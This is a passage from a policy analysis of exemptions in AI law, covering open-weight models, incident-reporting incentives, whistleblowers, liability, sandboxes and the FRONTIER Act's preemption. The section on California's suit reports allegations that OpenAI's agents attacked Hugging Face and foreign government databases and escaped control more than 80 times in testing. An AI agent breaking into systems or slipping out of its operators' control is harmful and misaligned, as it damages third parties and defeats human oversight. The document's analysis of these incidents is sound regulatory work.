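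These figures don't show the gap steadily closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the hacking gap had narrowed by July. But Epoch AI's average gap in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that laboratories haven't released.

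There is now direct evidence that attackers use open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to other companies' models bought from illegal resellers. These attacks are quick and cost little to run. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

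Supporters of exemption can cite the same NCSC statement. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. Because criminals also buy illegal access to closed models, the statement doesn't show how many of the attacks depended on open ones.

A finding from Epoch AI in October is harder to dismiss. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might do the same work, but its provider could notice and close the account, which nobody can do with GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

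Closed models have usually reached a given capability level months before an open model does. Releasing the open model makes the same ability available without monitoring or a way to withdraw it. AISI regards the interval as time for defenders to prepare. That is a stronger argument for duties that help defenders use those months than for a general ban on publishing weights.

### Graded release and the EU threshold

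*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, would let developers release most models openly. If a model exceeded agreed safety thresholds but was useful to science, only vetted researchers could download it, after applying for access much as they do for medical data in the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a closed environment without obtaining the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for either kind of access.

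Restricted release, which gives the model files only to vetted researchers, is sensible for the few most capable models, but it would not work as a residual duty for exempted systems. No government or industry body has set the thresholds it needs, and vetting researchers takes money and staff that small developers lack. If even one researcher leaked the files, the model would also become openly available.

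The EU already grades duties in a simple way, because an open-source model trained with more than 10^25 operations loses its exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties. According to a recital that Castro reproduces from a draft of the Act, early notice matters most for open releases because compliance may be harder to achieve after publication. Once anyone can download the weights, a provider can't usefully protect them from theft, and it can track serious incidents only if somebody tells it about them.

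Staged release offers a cheaper opportunity for outside testing. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, outsiders could test the model while the company could still withhold the weights. AISI planned to run its comparable tests of an earlier model, Kimi K3, only after the weights came out. A developer that already sells access could give a testing body free use of the model a few weeks before publishing the weights, at almost no cost.

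### Developers in China

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, so a duty on original developers may not reach the most important ones. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU has no leverage over such a developer, which has no office or assets in Europe, loses no revenue if Europeans stop using its free model, and can't block them from downloading it. He cites Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in European data protection fines. He also reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose their basic training data.

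He overstates his case when he places DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi entirely beyond the EU's reach. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is working with Siemens to build the model into Siemens's software, Huxiu reports, so it has business in Europe to lose. Since August, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers could hurt a company that sells services in Europe, but the Commission can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

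Voluntary codes reach these developers even less. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content by early August, and according to Huxiu none was a Chinese developer of large models. China might restrict the publication of model weights. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts expect China's rules may change as the models approach the frontier. New restrictions would leave existing copies in circulation.

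Authorities can reach the hosts, modifiers and deployers who bring a foreign model into their country more easily than they can reach its developer. At present these people may not know what they are running. The House committee's report found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, describes regulators' concern that "open-source" products may rely on Chinese models without the buyer's knowledge. If suppliers honestly recorded the parent model, buyers could find out what they were using, even if the original developer never responded to authorities.

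### Testing a package of four duties

Four light duties would fit this allocation. The costs below use the Commission's rate of €40 an hour, except for computing.

| Duty | Who performs it | Rough cost | If a foreign developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation summary | Original developer | Minutes to state that there were no tests | An authority must test the model itself |
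| Contact point for reports | Developer and host | €40 to set up | The host can receive reports |
| Passing on known serious misuse | Whoever learns of it | €40 per report | Hosts and deployers still report |
| Lineage declaration | Developer and modifier; deployer keeps a record | €7 per release | Modifiers and deployers still comply |

The evaluation summary should describe the tests that the developer ran, or state that it ran none. Requiring the tests themselves would cost more, mainly because experts have to build them, and a small developer has no such experts. Computing is a smaller expense. AISI gave each model up to five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and ten runs of a long simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. That comes to at most 1.875 billion tokens, which would cost about $860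 for GLM-5.2 and $22 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the per-token cost of the long attack.

A public institute could therefore offer to run its own tests on request. The AI Office would struggle to do this for many developers, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It could start with models whose general ability is close to that of the best open models. A summary can also mislead, because results depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out a model's abilities. AISI suspects that its own results slightly understate what open models can do because it made no special effort to do this, and a developer that wants a reassuring result can make even less effort.

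The contact point should be private, since owners on Hugging Face hid two of the public discussions in which users alleged violations of the AI Act. Small projects are often abandoned, so the host should provide a default form and forward serious reports to the authority if nobody answers within, say, a week. In the EU, companies that build on a general-purpose model can now also complain about its provider to the AI Office, as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains.

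The duty to pass on misuse will probably produce few reports because victims rarely find out which model an attacker used, as Hugging Face's experience in July showed. The duty is still worth having because it requires no work until a report arrives, and because a developer that hears of several similar attacks may be the only one who can connect them.

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights with no summary or contact address. A hobbyist in Madrid fine-tunes it for logistics and uploads her version to an American host. A freight company in Antwerp runs that version as an agent, and the agent breaks into a customer's computers. Under the package, the freight company reports the break-in and names the model. The authority uses the hobbyist's declaration to identify the original model, and the host can list other published versions derived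 from it. The authority can then warn their publishers within days, without any help from the Chinese developer.

If a criminal instead downloads the same weights and attacks the same customer, he reports nothing and keeps no record for anyone to inspect. The authority might learn which model he used only if the police seize his computer.

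## Enforcement, protection for those who report, and preemption

A law can require a company to report that its AI agent broke into a customer's computers, but the company may decide that nobody will find out. Regulators don't routinely inspect exempt developers. The duties that still apply to these developers are therefore effective only if staying silent would hurt them more than reporting, or if someone else can report the incident.

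### When silence pays

Suppose a company with €4 million in annual turnover learns that its agent has broken into a supplier's computers. Writing the report costs *C* = €40 in staff time. If the incident becomes known, the company loses *D* = €50,000 in cancelled contracts. If the company stays silent, there is a *p* = 10% chance that someone else exposes the incident, in which case the company loses *D* and also pays a fine *F*. The AI Act caps most fines on a small firm at 3% of turnover, so *F* would be at most €120,000 if lawmakers used the same cap for a residual duty.

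Reporting costs *C* + *D*, or €50,040, while staying silent costs *p* × (*D* + *F*) on average, or €17,000. A company that cares only about money will therefore stay silent unless its incentives change.

| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €50,040 | €17,000 | Silence |
| No fine | €50,040 | €5,000 | Silence |
| Fine of €500,000 | €50,040 | €55,000 | Reporting |
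| 30% chance of discovery | €50,040 | €51,000 | Reporting |
| Confidential report, costing only €5,000 in lost business | €5,040 | €17,000 | Reporting |

Without a fine, staying silent is cheaper for the company than reporting, however likely discovery is. Confidentiality has the largest effect. The fine must exceed €450,000 to make a public report worthwhile, but just over €400 is enough if the report is confidential. In practice, the difference between these fines would be smaller after a break-in, because the company should also warn the victim, who may tell others.

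Many firms also fail to report because they don't know they have to, as OSHA found with severe injuries. Fines can't influence these firms, but lawmakers can reach them more cheaply by having hosting platforms and business registries tell developers about the duty to report.

### Fines scaled to size

| Law | Who can be fined for not reporting | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
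| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Every frontier developer | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of any size | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; for small firms, whichever is lower |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers with a duty to report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

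The fines in Illinois, like those in California and New York, don't apply to smaller frontier developers, although those developers must still report incidents. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The FRONTIER Act would close that gap, but the US House of Representatives text scales the duties to a company's size without scaling the fines. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue that reported a month late could owe $30 million. Courts would probably impose less, but a small developer would have to plan for the maximum.

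The AI Act's lower cap for small firms works better for a residual duty. The cap doesn't apply to providers of general-purpose models, although the Commission must keep its fines on them proportionate. EU cybersecurity law exempts open-source stewards from fines altogether, but authorities can rely on corrective orders there because stewards are established organisations they can find.

### Losing the exemption

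A law could also revoke a developer's exemption for hiding an incident. Suppose the company in the example sells a hiring tool that it has judged not to be high-risk. If losing the exemption would force it to spend €400,000 on complying with the full high-risk regime, the expected cost of hiding the incident would rise from €17,000 to €57,000, and reporting would become cheaper. If compliance cost €10,000, as the Commission estimates, hiding the incident would still be cheaper, at €18,000.

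This penalty suits the EU's self-assessment rule because the provider would then fall under an existing, stricter regime. It works poorly with compute thresholds, since rules written for models trained with more than 10^26 operations make little sense for a model trained with a hundredth as many. It would also hurt customers if the tool had to leave the market at once. Lawmakers should reserve it for deliberate concealment and give the provider time to comply.

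### Limits on using a report against its author

US aviation has a well-tested system of leniency for pilots who report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule has ten days to report it to a confidential programme run by NASA. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it normally waives the fine or licence suspension. This leniency does not cover crimes or accidents.

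Other laws protect only the report itself. In Germany, authorities can't use a company's notification of a data breach in proceedings to fine that company unless it consents, but they can still act on evidence from other sources. CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents, bars governments from basing enforcement solely on a report made under it, with some exceptions.

For serious AI incidents, the narrower protection, which covers the report but not the conduct, is better. Forgiving the conduct would let a reckless developer escape punishment by reporting it, while protecting only the report leaves the developer no worse off than if it had said nothing. The FRONTIER Act contains neither protection. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the incident reports, and nothing in the bill would stop them from using a report as the starting point for a lawsuit under their own state's laws.

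### Employees who speak up

Discovery is more likely when employees can safely report violations. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 30% changes the company's best choice, even if the fine stays the same.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside those roles who discovers a problem may have to rely on general employment law. Employees of developers below the threshold of 10^26 training operations also have to rely on general employment law.

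General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report rule violations, so they offer less protection when an exemption removes the rule. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, identifies this weakness in the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that would protect only reports of violations of federal law. State laws already protect such reports. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because it also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety or national security that involve no violation. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

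The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so it might protect someone who reveals that a "research" model is serving paying customers. The directive probably would not protect an employee who reveals that a properly exempt system hurt someone.

A residual duty to report incidents would partly solve the problem, because hiding one would become a breach that an employee could lawfully expose. Protection should also extend to contractors, who run many tests for AI companies.

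### Liability that exemptions leave standing

An exemption from AI law doesn't normally stop an injured person from suing. The EU's 2024 *Product Liability Directive* treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless.

The directive helps claimants who can't inspect the software. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. But a company that deletes its logs every night could still say it has none, so a duty to preserve records after an incident would make the right to disclosure more useful.

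The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that builds such software into its product is responsible for the resulting product. If a volunteer's model causes a medical device to injure a patient, the patient can claim under the directive from the device maker but not from the volunteer.

In the oxygen example, a small company's agent cancelled deliveries and a patient in Lyon went to hospital. Under these rules, the patient could claim from the company, because it sells the agent commercially. The oxygen supplier could not, because only natural persons can claim. Discrimination is not covered as such, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software would have to use other laws.

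Some exemptions weaken the claim without removing it. A court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, but a claimant can't use this presumption where an exemption lifted the requirements. The directive also doesn't cover a model that its developer never placed on the market. A victim like Hugging Face would have to rely on national negligence law, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made such claims easier in AI cases.

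### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The attack probably fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two areas of law that were not written for AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community's shared rights.

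The complaint makes several allegations:

- OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, so the attack was foreseeable;
- it misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring;
- its agents also attacked other systems, including foreign government databases that held health information;
- it admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing;
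- it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

No court has ruled on these claims. Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. He wants the court to order OpenAI to end the danger and pay penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law.

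If the figure of 80 is right, the suit has already made public something that no AI law required OpenAI to disclose. It also shows the limits of relying on general law as a minimum safeguard. The state has a large legal staff and subpoena powers, and it sued four months after the attack, yet it still complains that it lacks basic facts. Few authorities would put that much effort into a case against a company with twelve employees.

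The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI promised. A developer that had published nothing about its safety practices would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone, so the law may encourage companies to say less. The nuisance claim avoids this problem, but the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and courts have little experience applying that test to software.

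Florida sued OpenAI under general law before California did. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and product liability, and an attempt to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. The product liability counts may matter most for exempt developers, because if a court treats ChatGPT as a product, it could treat a small firm's chatbot as one too, whatever its training compute.

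### Waivers with conditions

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority relaxes some rules for a company while the company tests a product under supervision. The company applies and accepts conditions, so the authority knows whom it has exempted and can withdraw the waiver.

| Programme | What it relaxes | What participants must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Fines, if the company follows the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith | Serious incidents during real-world tests |
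| Texas, up to 36 months | Specified state laws and licences | Every quarter: performance, risk reduction, and feedback from users and others affected |
| Utah, usually one year at first | Penalties and some state rules, under an individual agreement | Incidents that harm consumers, breach privacy or misuse data, plus whatever the agreement requires |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Specified federal regulations, for two years, renewable up to ten | Harm to consumers and certain other incidents, within 72 hours |

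The EU's sandbox is the most cautious. The AI Act still applies inside it, the company remains liable for damage to others, and the authority can stop a test that poses a serious risk. Texas can waive more, but not the state's core prohibitions on harmful AI, such as the ban on developing a system to encourage suicide. Texas's quarterly reports suit gradual problems but would arrive too late to help during an attack.

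Utah can tailor the conditions to each product. When it let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, the agreement required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. That is a good way to test a prediction that a product is low-risk, though an authority could not negotiate such terms with thousands of small developers.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and it has not become law. Critics object that it would let the White House's science office override the agencies that wrote the safety rules. But its reporting duty is stronger than the one most exempt developers have today. A company that asked for a waiver would have to report harm within 72 hours, while a company below a compute threshold would be exempt automatically and would not have to report harm.

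### Preemption as an exemption from state law

Preemption occurs when a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. For a developer, it has the same effect as an exemption, because duties that used to apply no longer do. Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. When a similar proposal emerged that November, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

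Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. In exchange, large frontier developers would face federal transparency rules, independent audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those affected, along with California's law on training-data summaries and part of its law on content marking.

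Bullock expects courts to read the phrase more broadly than the sponsors might like. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state rule about selling AI could be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and would block laws that states might pass from 2027 through 2029.

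### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. The bill places developers in three tiers, with the money measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
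| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of internal risks |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

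Because a company must pass both the revenue and spending tests, a laboratory that spent $8 billion on AI but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The bill also classifies some companies differently from state law. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending over three years would be large under California's law but not under the bill. One with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending would be large only under the bill.

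The bill would displace state rules on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. This preemption is narrower than the draft's ban on regulating development, but it has no end date. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate deployers. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, since neither of its legal bases targets AI developers.

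The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Protecting as much as it displaces

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He was criticising the June draft, but this is also a good test for the FRONTIER Act, and the bill mostly meets it for frontier developers. It would extend fines to smaller frontier developers, require reports of stolen weights even before anyone is hurt, and apply audits nationwide. It includes no whistleblower protections, but it probably leaves California's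 in place, because the three subjects it covers concern disclosures by developers, not their employees.

The bill fails the test for everybody else because its federal duties bind only developers above 10^26 operations, yet its ban on state rules covers anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model. If Oregon wanted to make every developer report when its model put someone in hospital, the federal law would probably forbid that rule and require nothing of smaller developers in its place. The ban applies to "new substantive obligations", so a court might decide that it spares state laws already in force, but this would not help here because no state yet requires small developers to report such incidents.

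Supporters of a single national rule still have a strong case that applies to small developers as much as to large ones. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules while focusing on the largest developers. If all 50 states required a different reporting form, at €40 each, a developer would spend €2,000 to report one incident, compared with €40 for a single national form. A company would also have to track changes in 50 laws even if it never had an incident.

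Bullock adds that the federal government has far more capacity to write detailed rules and check compliance. California can't make xAI publish more than a bare safety framework, and Illinois lets companies pay their own auditors but has no licensing system to stop auditors from competing to be lenient. Without a federal law, Bullock argues, officials will improvise, as they did in June with the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act would instead require written reasons for emergency orders and limit provisional ones to about 45 days.

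These arguments support a single rule but don't require exempting anyone from it. Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal duty replaces state duties of the same kind. For the FRONTIER Act, that would mean either displacing state rules only for frontier developers or adding a short federal reporting duty for all other developers. The second option would cost small companies less because they would have only one form to learn.

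The EU has already chosen uniform rules. According to a recital in the AI Act, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it allows them to. If France tried to require exempt developers to report hospital admissions, a developer could argue that the Act's exemption also protected it from French law. EU lawmakers would probably have to add the duty themselves.
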